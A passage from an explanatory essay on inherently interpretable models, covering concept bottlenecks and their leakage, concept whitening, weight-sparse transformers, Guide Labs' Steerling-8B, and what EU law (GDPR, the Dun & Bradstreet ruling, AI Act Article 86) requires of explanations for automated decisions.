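| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In grading knee arthritis, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This is an unusually favourable case, because doctors define the arthritis grade by these signs. Nobody has a similar list of signs for a cancer that will appear in five years, and a bottleneck built from radiologists' existing concepts might have left out the asymmetry that AsymMirai relies on.

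The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If the network reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees that it is a blemish on the film, she can change that value and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded values. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best when all ten concepts were corrected, presumably because f had learned from correct values. A joint version with a very small λ got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts, so its "bone spur" value evidently encoded something other than whether there was a bone spur.

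Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to try to recover the ten concepts from the ordinary network after training. The typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. This supports Rudin's preference for building in the structure one wants to read, although a more flexible method might have recovered more. They added that, even with a good probe, it was unclear how to change a finished network's representation of one concept without affecting others. Researchers have since made some progress on this, for example by replacing Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

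### What else a concept value can carry

Suppose the bank's pay-slip network outputs 0.91 for "stable income" when the applicant lives in the north of the city and 0.93 when she lives in the south. Both values mean yes, but a later layer could treat them differently, a problem researchers call leakage. The bank would still mention only her income in its explanation.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee networks with a single concept in the bottleneck to test whether its value carried other information about the grade. A network that used only that concept should do about as well as a formula given the radiologists' value for it. The formula's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. The single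 value must therefore have carried a great deal of other information about the grade.

Independent and sequential training came much closer to the formula, but the sequential networks still slightly outperformed it on nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that some leakage remained. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the legs. These results look bad for the network, but Rudin distrusts saliency maps as explanations, and the researchers suspect that the maps may not suit this kind of network.

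Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a stronger demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They also removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A model that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time. With sequential training, the network was right 69% of the time.

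The extra information came from the network's degree of confidence. An estimate such as 0.02 for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Some digits lie closer to that boundary than others, so the estimate carries some information about which digit the image shows. This happens without g being trained on the final task, so sequential training doesn't prevent it.

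Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated conditions held, but the bottleneck included only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a random yes case above a random no case. Using the true values of the two conditions, they got at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two values also carried information about the third condition. Adding a spare, unlabelled value to hold that condition didn't reliably help.

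Rounding each concept to yes or no would fix the pay-slip example, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the images. Comparing predictions made with rounded and unrounded values is still a useful check. If rounding makes the predictions much worse, either the concepts are inadequate or the network has been using something other than the concepts.

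### Concept whitening

Rudin's group has also proposed changing an ordinary layer so that its axes correspond to concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) first object to looking for concepts in a network that has already been trained. A common method is to collect pictures of, say, aeroplanes and find the direction in a layer's activations that best represents them. This assumes that the network keeps aeroplanes together in one region and that a direction can distinguish them from other things. Training for accuracy doesn't require either, so these assumptions may be false.

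Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their average activations are (10, 1) for pictures of aeroplanes and (10, −1) for pictures of beds. Measured from zero, these two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so aeroplanes and beds look like almost the same concept. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Chen, Bei and Rudin accept that this problem is easy to fix. The problem is harder when the activations are stretched so far along one direction that unrelated concepts still point roughly the same way after subtracting the average.

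Their module replaces a list of activations z with

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ).

Here μ is the average, so subtracting it centres the data. The table W rescales and recombines the activations so that every axis has the same spread and no two axes are correlated, which is called whitening. The table Q then rotates the result. Rotation doesn't undo whitening, so Q can be trained to give pictures of aeroplanes the largest values on the first axis, pictures of beds the largest on the second, and so on. Training alternates between the main task and this alignment, so the rest of the network adapts to the new axes.

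Adding the module to four networks that classify scenes changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point after one extra pass through the data. The similarity between pictures of different concepts averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 in a whitened one, where 1 means they are as similar as pictures of the same concept. Training an ordinary network to tell the concepts apart gave 0.85. Chen, Bei and Rudin report similar results for 9,058 images of skin lesions, with "patient under 20" and "lesion of at least 10 mm" as the concepts.

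The objection is a good reason not to trust a concept direction until someone has tested it, but it is less damaging to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Researchers can centre and whiten the activations of a finished network with the same formula, though they cannot make that network concentrate its information about aeroplanes along one axis. Sparse autoencoders don't need features to be at right angles, but they make other assumptions that ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

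Whitening doesn't guarantee pure concepts either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated even though one determines the other. For example, x and x² are uncorrelated if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on handwritten digits and found they could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes, including axes assigned to a different concept.

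Researchers also have to find out what an axis responds to. In an early layer, the "aeroplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. Chen, Bei and Rudin discovered this by looking at the images with the highest values on that axis, which is also how researchers label features in networks that weren't designed to be readable. They say the method gives some insight into a network but not a full understanding of its computations.

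### Recent repairs and medical versions

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses leakage directly. An ordinary bottleneck trains each value to predict its concept. The new version also trains the concept to predict the value. Training then penalizes the network for giving different values to two applicants who both have stable incomes, which makes it less likely to encode their districts in the second decimal place.

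Removing leakage doesn't make the concepts correct. *ReCAP* (2026) points out that a network can reach the right diagnosis from wrongly predicted concepts, giving a doctor a correct answer with false evidence. It proposes asking for concepts one at a time and using as few as possible. If a network gets each concept right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 60% with ten concepts and 81% with four.

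*AnyBottle* (2026) trains a bottleneck to match a black box and has an automated agent name the concepts, so people don't have to label them by hand. It warns that the bottleneck may copy the black box's shortcuts, and recommends that people review the names before anyone uses them for important decisions. A hospital could replace the black box with such a bottleneck. But if it kept the black box and used the bottleneck to explain it, the bottleneck would be the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin objects to.

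Prototype networks have spread to medical data, and *ProtoSSL* (2026) cites versions for heart recordings, mammograms and tissue slides. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025), a network looks for signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity. It finds the most similar recordings in its training data and averages their labels. A neurologist can look at those recordings and see which electrodes counted most.

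*PIME* (2026) uses prototypes to diagnose brain disorders from scans and addresses the complaint that prototypes are unstable. When its designers doubled the prototypes from 14 to 28, the brain regions it highlighted overlapped by 90%. This suggests the method is consistent, but a network could consistently rely on the same scanner artefact. The designers leave testing on new patients at several hospitals to future work. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found none that addressed the problems of safety and practical use. They note that many of these networks take images only 224 pixels wide, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels.

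### How much is readable by design

| Design | What people can read by design | What they must examine after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | The weighted sum, and the training patch behind each prototype | Why the network treats two patches as similar |
| Concept bottleneck | Which values reach the last stage, and the formula there if it is simple | Whether each value is correct and carries nothing else |
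| Concept whitening | Which axis is meant for which concept | What the axis responds to, and how later layers use it |

Only a tiny part of these networks is readable. The ResNet-152 version of ProtoPNet has about 150 layers before the prototypes and one simple layer after them. Even the last stage isn't always readable. Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum for bird species but a small neural network for knees, and replacing that network with a weighted sum made corrections less effective.

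The unreadable part can also be where most of the mistakes happen. When the last stage of Margeloiu and colleagues' independently trained knee network was given the radiologists' own values for all ten concepts, its typical error was 0.16. With the network's estimates, the error was 0.44. A doctor who could follow only the last stage would not see how most of the error arose.

A concept bottleneck can still be much safer than a black box if a person can check the concepts. A radiologist can check an x-ray for a bone spur without knowing how the network found one. If the network outputs only yes-or-no concepts and a simple formula calculates the diagnosis from them, she can verify everything the diagnosis depends on. Rudin accepts organ-outlining software on the same grounds. But a radiologist who has to judge every sign herself saves little time, and she can't judge signs she doesn't know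 how to recognise.

Prototypes are harder to check, because a person can't look at two image patches and confirm that their similarity should be 4.392. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and seeing whether the prototype still matches. Researchers could also trace circuits in the earlier layers. Their question would be narrower than usual, such as what makes this network report a bone spur, and they could test their answer against a labelled value.

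## Language models trained to be readable

Radiologists already had names for the ten concepts in the knee x-ray network, but nobody has a similar list for everything a language model might write about. Rudin doubts that anyone can yet say what an interpretable language model would be. Researchers have still tried to build something close to one by changing how they train the model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers restrict a network's activations or connections so that its circuits are small enough to read, while those who favour interpretable models add a layer of named concepts.

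### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce the number of polysemantic neurons by replacing the function that turns a neuron's total into its activation. As Barez and colleagues explain, their softmax linear unit makes the neurons in a layer compete. If the totals are u₁, …, uₙ, the activation of neuron i is

aᵢ = uᵢ × exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)).

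If the totals for a layer's four neurons are 4, 1, 1 and 1, their activations are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four totals are 2, each activation is only 0.5. One neuron that responds strongly to a property therefore has a much larger activation than any of four neurons that share it. Using this activation function increased the number of neurons that represented one recognisable thing.

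But the suppressed neurons still had small activations that mixed many features together. A later step, layer normalisation, rescales activations to a standard overall size, so it could make these small values large enough for the rest of the network to use. Barez and colleagues call this smuggling. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to squeeze many properties into few neurons, and that researchers may have to constrain the whole network.

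### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make language models readable by restricting their connections. Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it is less able to mix unrelated properties, and a researcher has fewer connections to trace.

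Each training step makes an ordinary update to all the weights, then keeps those farthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough. The models learned better when they started with all their weights, so the researchers gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. They also allowed only about one activation in four to be nonzero.

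To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as ending a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then gave every component a switch that, when off, freezes the component at its average activation. Each component is a single neuron or one of the numbers that a layer reads, writes or uses to direct attention. A separate training process adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to keep both the error on the task and the number of active components low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

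No known method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in a reasonable time, and this one often kept components that did almost nothing, which the researchers removed by hand. Even so, when a sparse model and an ordinary ("dense") model had the same loss on their training data, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string (a piece of text inside a program) can begin with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit that determines the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections.

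The circuit begins with two neurons in the first layer. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other distinguishes between them, and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to determine which position it attends to and the second to determine what it copies.

In symbols, let dᵢ be the detector's value at token i and tᵢ the value of the type neuron. The head gives token i the weight

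wᵢ = exp(q × dᵢ) / (sum of exp(q × dⱼ) over all tokens j so far),

where q is roughly constant, and outputs the sum of wᵢ × tᵢ. Suppose q is 6 and there are 20 tokens, with d equal to 1 for the opening mark and 0 for the others. The opening mark then gets more than 95% of the weight. If its type value is 1, the output is close to 1 and the model closes with a double mark. If it is −1, the model closes with a single one.

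This account covers how the model decides where to attend, a step that circuit tracing leaves out. It also has no error terms, because every part belongs to the model itself. But it describes only what these parts do in this task. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the parts also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

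### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit let the researchers predict something they had not yet seen. A Python list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, while a flat list ends with one. The model tells them apart by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, it writes two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested long nested lists on the complete model, not only on the circuit, and it did write too few brackets. They also correctly predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it write too many at the end of a flat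 list.

This is much better evidence than a match on ordinary inputs. The researchers chose the circuit because it could do the task, yet they could also use it to predict when the whole model would fail. A surrogate fitted to the model's usual outputs could easily have missed both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may count brackets in a similar way to this model, although a different method could have the same weakness.

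### Checks the circuits don't pass

The researchers also tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit could still do its task when everything else was frozen at its average, and the rest of the model did badly when only the circuit was frozen. Both results concern outputs, and using the average is lenient, because if a component doesn't matter, the circuit should still work with that component set to any value it normally takes.

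A stricter method called causal scrubbing requires that kind of replacement and also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron signals only that a string is open, it shouldn't matter whether its activation is 2 or 5. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that their circuits meet this second requirement for some tasks but not others, and are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

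They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. In harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several components that also had other functions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging, but the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so a list of explained weights would still leave much of the model unexplained.

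### The price of sparsity

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run.

Better software could reduce this inefficiency but not remove it. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. The researchers put the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations a second for block multiplication and about 60 trillion for everything else. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

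In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. The researchers could improve both by adding neurons without adding nonzero weights, since each neuron then has fewer connections. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Krueger hoped people might build an understandable system first and make it more capable later, but this one has so far been hard to scale up. It would also rarely count as an equally accurate alternative to a commercial language model under Rudin's mandate.

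### Bridges to ordinary models

Since sparse models cannot replace large dense ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer with bridges, which translate the activations of one into those of the other. During training, they ran the early layers of one model, passed the activations across a bridge to the remaining layers of the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's output. This penalty pushes the sparse model to match the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

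They then gave the dense model code that opened a string with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they worked out how to change the number that records the type of mark to indicate a single one. When they used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

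Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. The approach also brings back the fidelity dilemma, because a bridged sparse model is another replacement model and can differ from the original wherever the bridges translate badly. The researchers hope to limit the computation needed by training such models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, where failing to copy a mechanism would be a serious omission.

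### Adding concepts to a language model

Researchers who start from concept bottlenecks put the readable part near the output. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), individual neurons learn named concepts, which the model uses to classify text. The method works on datasets of more than 500,000 texts and doesn't need another large language model to label the concepts.

Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Gao, Meng and colleagues' survey explains that the version that writes text adds a second pathway without labels. If someone switches off the concept "negative tone", the model could still write negatively through this pathway, so the designers train the pathway to carry as little information about the named concepts as possible.

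Guide Labs, an American company, has built a much larger model on similar lines. Its chief executive, Adebayo, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer and understand. Andreas Madsen, who had earlier criticised the track record of post-hoc methods, helped build the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say that post-hoc methods look for structure that nothing in ordinary training encourages. They cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders found different features when researchers changed only the random starting point, and in which random versions did as well as trained ones on some tests.

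### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. It learns by filling in words blanked out of its training text, and it can write several tokens at once.

The company first built a list of concepts with its software, Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. A separate model then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling therefore learned what "sports" means mostly from another network's labels, whereas Koh and colleagues' knee network learned from radiologists.

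An ordinary transformer processes the text and produces a list of numbers, h, for each position. Steerling rebuilds h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, comes from the labelled concepts, which Guide Labs calls known. The second, u, comes from about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovered during training. The third, ε, is whatever those two leave out. Each concept has its own direction, and k and u are sums of these directions, each weighted by how active its concept is.

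The model scores a possible next token y by multiplying each entry of h by a corresponding weight and adding up the results. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score(y) = sum of the contributions of all the concepts + contribution of the remainder.

If the concept "job loss" has activation 0.8 and adds 2.5 points per unit to the score for the word "temporary", it contributes exactly 2 points. Setting its activation to zero lowers the score by 2. Unlike a coefficient in a LIME surrogate, these 2 points are part of the model's own calculation.

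The split is exact by construction, however, so it would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing and the remainder produced the whole output. The split is more useful when the remainder is small. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to each token on text the model had not seen. This figure is the company's own and combines known and discovered concepts. Nobody chose the meanings of the discovered concepts, so someone has to work them out after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

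Even a small remainder can decide the outcome. Suppose the bank uses Steerling to summarise the applicant's letter explaining her missed payment, and the model must call her money problems either temporary or permanent. These scores are invented.

| Word | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temporary | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| permanent | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.4 |

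The concepts supply more than 84% of each total and favour "permanent", but the remainder changes the result to "temporary". Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several standard tests, which suggests it doesn't often matter there. Steerling calculates the remainder's contribution to every word, so a loan officer could see when it changed the result.

### Blanking out words

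Steerling can also estimate how much each word in a prompt mattered. It replaces one token with a blank and measures the change in the score:

effect of token i = score with the token − score with a blank in its place.

Deleting a word from an ordinary model's input means putting something in its place, and the model's reaction may be meaningless if it wasn't trained on anything like the replacement. Steerling encountered blanks throughout its training, so it has learned how to interpret a missing word, which gives this method an advantage over LIME and SHAP. But the method can still mislead when two words carry the same information. If the applicant's letter mentions her redundancy twice, blanking out either mention alone might not change the output.

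As a third kind of explanation, Guide Labs offers the training texts most similar to an output. When it announced the model, it described this as showing the training data that "drove the output". In the technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues are more careful, saying that the method measures similarity and that they don't claim the texts caused the output.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the technical report, compares Steerling with six other models of about the same size on seven tests. Steerling averaged 51.6, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which each took about twice as much computation to train. It was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3 with about four times the computation.

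Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from one test of school mathematics, on which it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, its average would be 52.9, below 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Guide Labs gave Steerling extra training on code and mathematics, which may explain its higher score on that test. These comparisons are weak evidence of how much the concepts lower Steerling's scores, because the models also differ in their training data and design.

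In a better experiment, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer at many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the researchers calculate that it would make up less than 1% of a much larger model's. If the pattern holds, readable concepts would need far less extra computation than sparse weights, but nobody has tested whether it holds at the size of the most capable models.

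They also report that larger models were more interpretable by all four of their measures, including how accurately a model detects known concepts and how much of each prediction passes through concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that technical measures like these don't reliably show whether people can understand a model. Passing more of each prediction through concepts would help little if the increase came from discovered concepts that nobody could name.

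### An outside test

Guide Labs presents control as a major benefit. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding and suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use the concepts to correct mistakes in a medical task. They gave Steerling 400 short case descriptions. Doctors judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, and Steerling detected it in 51. Of the 132 hazards in cases that a doctor wrote for the study, it detected 47 and missed 85.

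The researchers identified the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards Steerling noticed and those it missed, and set these concepts to several levels. The best setting, zero, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made Steerling miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had previously noticed. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

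These numbers may mostly reflect unstable answers. Steerling's first answers identified about 36% of the hazards. If each new answer independently had the same 36% chance of identifying the hazard, we would expect about 30 corrections and 30 losses, which is close to the result for random concepts. The results also call for caution because Guide Labs had released Steerling as a base model, without further training to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues judged its answers by searching for keywords. They also describe its concepts as medical, although Atlas drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

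Still, the test doesn't support the claim that built-in concepts make a model easier to correct. Basu and colleagues had more success using a post-hoc method on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the average difference between its activations for hazards it detected and hazards it missed, and added this difference to its activations while it was answering. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and made the model miss only 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected. The two models differ in many ways, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

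The result is compatible with Steerling's exact arithmetic. Changing a concept changes the next token's score predictably, but a medical answer contains many tokens, and each new one changes the model's input. The model can also represent the same hazard through unchanged concepts or the remainder.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a different worry, that training a model's concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The concepts do affect the model's scores, because the model adds each concept's contribution to them. But as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues accept, a concept can also carry information that its label doesn't describe, so the label can be incomplete even when the concept's contribution is exact.

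### Other constraints

Gao, Meng and colleagues sort readable language models into five families, some of which are fundamentally different from both sparse weights and concept layers. A Backpack language model, for example, stores several fixed lists of numbers for each word, one for each of its senses. "Bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. To predict the next word, the model adds up the senses of the words so far, giving each a weight. Anyone can see how much a sense contributed and edit that sense, but a transformer computes these weights in a way nobody can read.

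Mixture-of-experts models contain many small networks and a router that chooses which of them handle each token. Some recent versions have hundreds of thousands of these networks, in the hope that each will do one recognisable job. Researchers can easily record which networks handle a token, but the record may explain little, because ordinary routers learn to share out the work evenly, not to sort it by subject. Researchers still have to find out what each network does.

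Barez and colleagues describe a method that makes attention sparse, so that each head attends to only a few tokens. Researchers can apply it to an existing language model with some further training, and performance stays close to the original. It also makes the graphs from circuit tracing easier to read. This could be a compromise that takes less computation than training a model from the beginning, but it simplifies only one part of the network.

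### How far the design goes

| Model | What designers constrain | What remains unexplained | Cost | Largest scale reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Number of nonzero weights | Which circuit does a task, and what its parts mean, until someone works it out | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models | Named concepts near the output | The layers below, and the unlabelled pathway when writing | A list of concepts and labels for them | Datasets of over 500,000 texts |
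| Steerling-8B | A sum of known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder | The layers below, the discovered concepts and the remainder | A small, steady loss in prediction, by the company's measurements | About 8 billion parameters |

All three models pass Gao, Meng and colleagues' test for intrinsic interpretability, because they use their readable parts to compute their outputs. They do less well by Rudin's standard, which requires people to be able to follow that computation.

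The designers of a weight-sparse transformer decide how many connections it has but not what any of them means. Researchers find each circuit after training and label it by hand, so the explanation is as post-hoc in its timing as one for any other network. The sparsity constraint makes that work easier and the result more precise, but it doesn't provide an explanation in advance, whereas a three-line points rule does.

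Steerling's designers chose the meanings of its known concepts in advance, but nearly all of the model is a transformer that computes which concepts are active, and they don't claim that people can understand that transformer. They promise only to answer particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word. If the bank's summary calls the applicant's problems permanent, Steerling can show that a concept such as "chronic debt" raised that word's score, and blanking out words in her letter may reveal which sentence activated the concept. Someone would have to reverse engineer the layers in between to learn how the model got from that sentence to that concept.

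## What high-stakes use requires of an explanation

Steerling's concepts might be enough for an engineer who wants to know why a word appeared in a summary, but an applicant who has been turned down needs grounds for disputing the decision. An explanation can serve at least three purposes in high-stakes work.

| Use | Who needs the explanation | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying one decision | The person affected | Which facts about her led to the result, and what she could dispute |
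| Finding faults before deployment | Developers and auditors | Whether the model relies on something it shouldn't |
| Judging whether a general-purpose model is safe | Developers and regulators | Whether it could do serious harm in situations nobody has tested |

A list of neurons that respond to postcodes might lead an auditor straight to a fault, yet it would be useless to the applicant.

### The right to an explanation in European law

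Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

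In her original essay, Rudin complained that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The main answer so far comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. Its explanation also included a score showing that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

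A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

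The Court of Justice set a different standard. CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because people can't readily understand either. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and complicated calculations don't excuse the agency from explaining. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far her result would have changed with different data.

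The Court's ruling settles much of what Rudin found unclear. An explanation must accurately describe the procedure actually applied, but it needn't be complete. The Court did not discuss surrogates, but a surrogate that relied on a defendant's neighbourhood when the model used his number of arrests would surely fail the accuracy requirement, however often their predictions matched.

### Whether a circuit would be enough

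The bank could easily meet the Court's standard with its three-line points rule. Publishing a formula with 130 factors would not meet it, so the owner of a model that is open to inspection may still have to explain it.

The bank could change the applicant's data and run its neural network again. Removing the missed payment might lower her estimated risk from 31% to 21%, which is below the bank's limit of 25%. That statement would be true of the network itself, and the bank could establish it without looking inside. But the bank would have to decide which changes to report. A network with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs, and changing two inputs together might matter even when changing either one alone doesn't.

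A circuit diagram with hundreds of neurons would resemble the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. A researcher could instead give the applicant a summary, for example that the network treats a missed payment as more serious when credit use is high. If researchers had tested the summary by intervening on the network, it would describe the procedure actually applied better than LIME could. But the applicant could learn nearly the same thing if the network were rerun a few times with different data.

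Circuits would add more when the input is a letter or a scan, because these inputs have no short list of values to change. With a letter, the bank might want to show that the phrase "between jobs" activated a feature for unemployment, which then lowered the score. But researchers' accounts of mechanisms also have the largest gaps for these inputs, so the bank would be relying on circuits where they are least dependable.

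### Who could check the explanation

CK had reason to suspect her explanation because it contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that agreed with the refusal would have given her no such reason. This worried the Vienna court, which argued that the right would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information. But the Court of Justice of the European Union did not require companies to give people enough information to verify an explanation themselves.

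The Court held that a company that claims the information is a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally refused access when that would reveal a business secret.

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority could presumably demand the weights of the bank's network and ask an expert to repeat the bank's interventions. But the expert might find a second circuit that fits the refusal just as well as the one the bank found. By contrast, anyone at the authority could check the points rule in a minute.

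### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in credit scoring, employment and the courts, but not to those used in critical infrastructure.

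Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. The GDPR covers some of these cases too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

A circuit could supply only part of an Article 86 explanation. The bank would also have to say how its loan officer used the score, which can't be learned from the network. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, and a bank that rents its model from a vendor may not have the weights it would need to trace a circuit.

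It is slightly unclear when people can start using this right. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027.

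Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its credit model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then.

How demanding the right will be is also uncertain. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a report by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court said the GDPR right has a similar purpose, so it might read Article 86 the same way. The GDPR itself may change. A draft regulation amending it was still before the European Parliament in August, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026).

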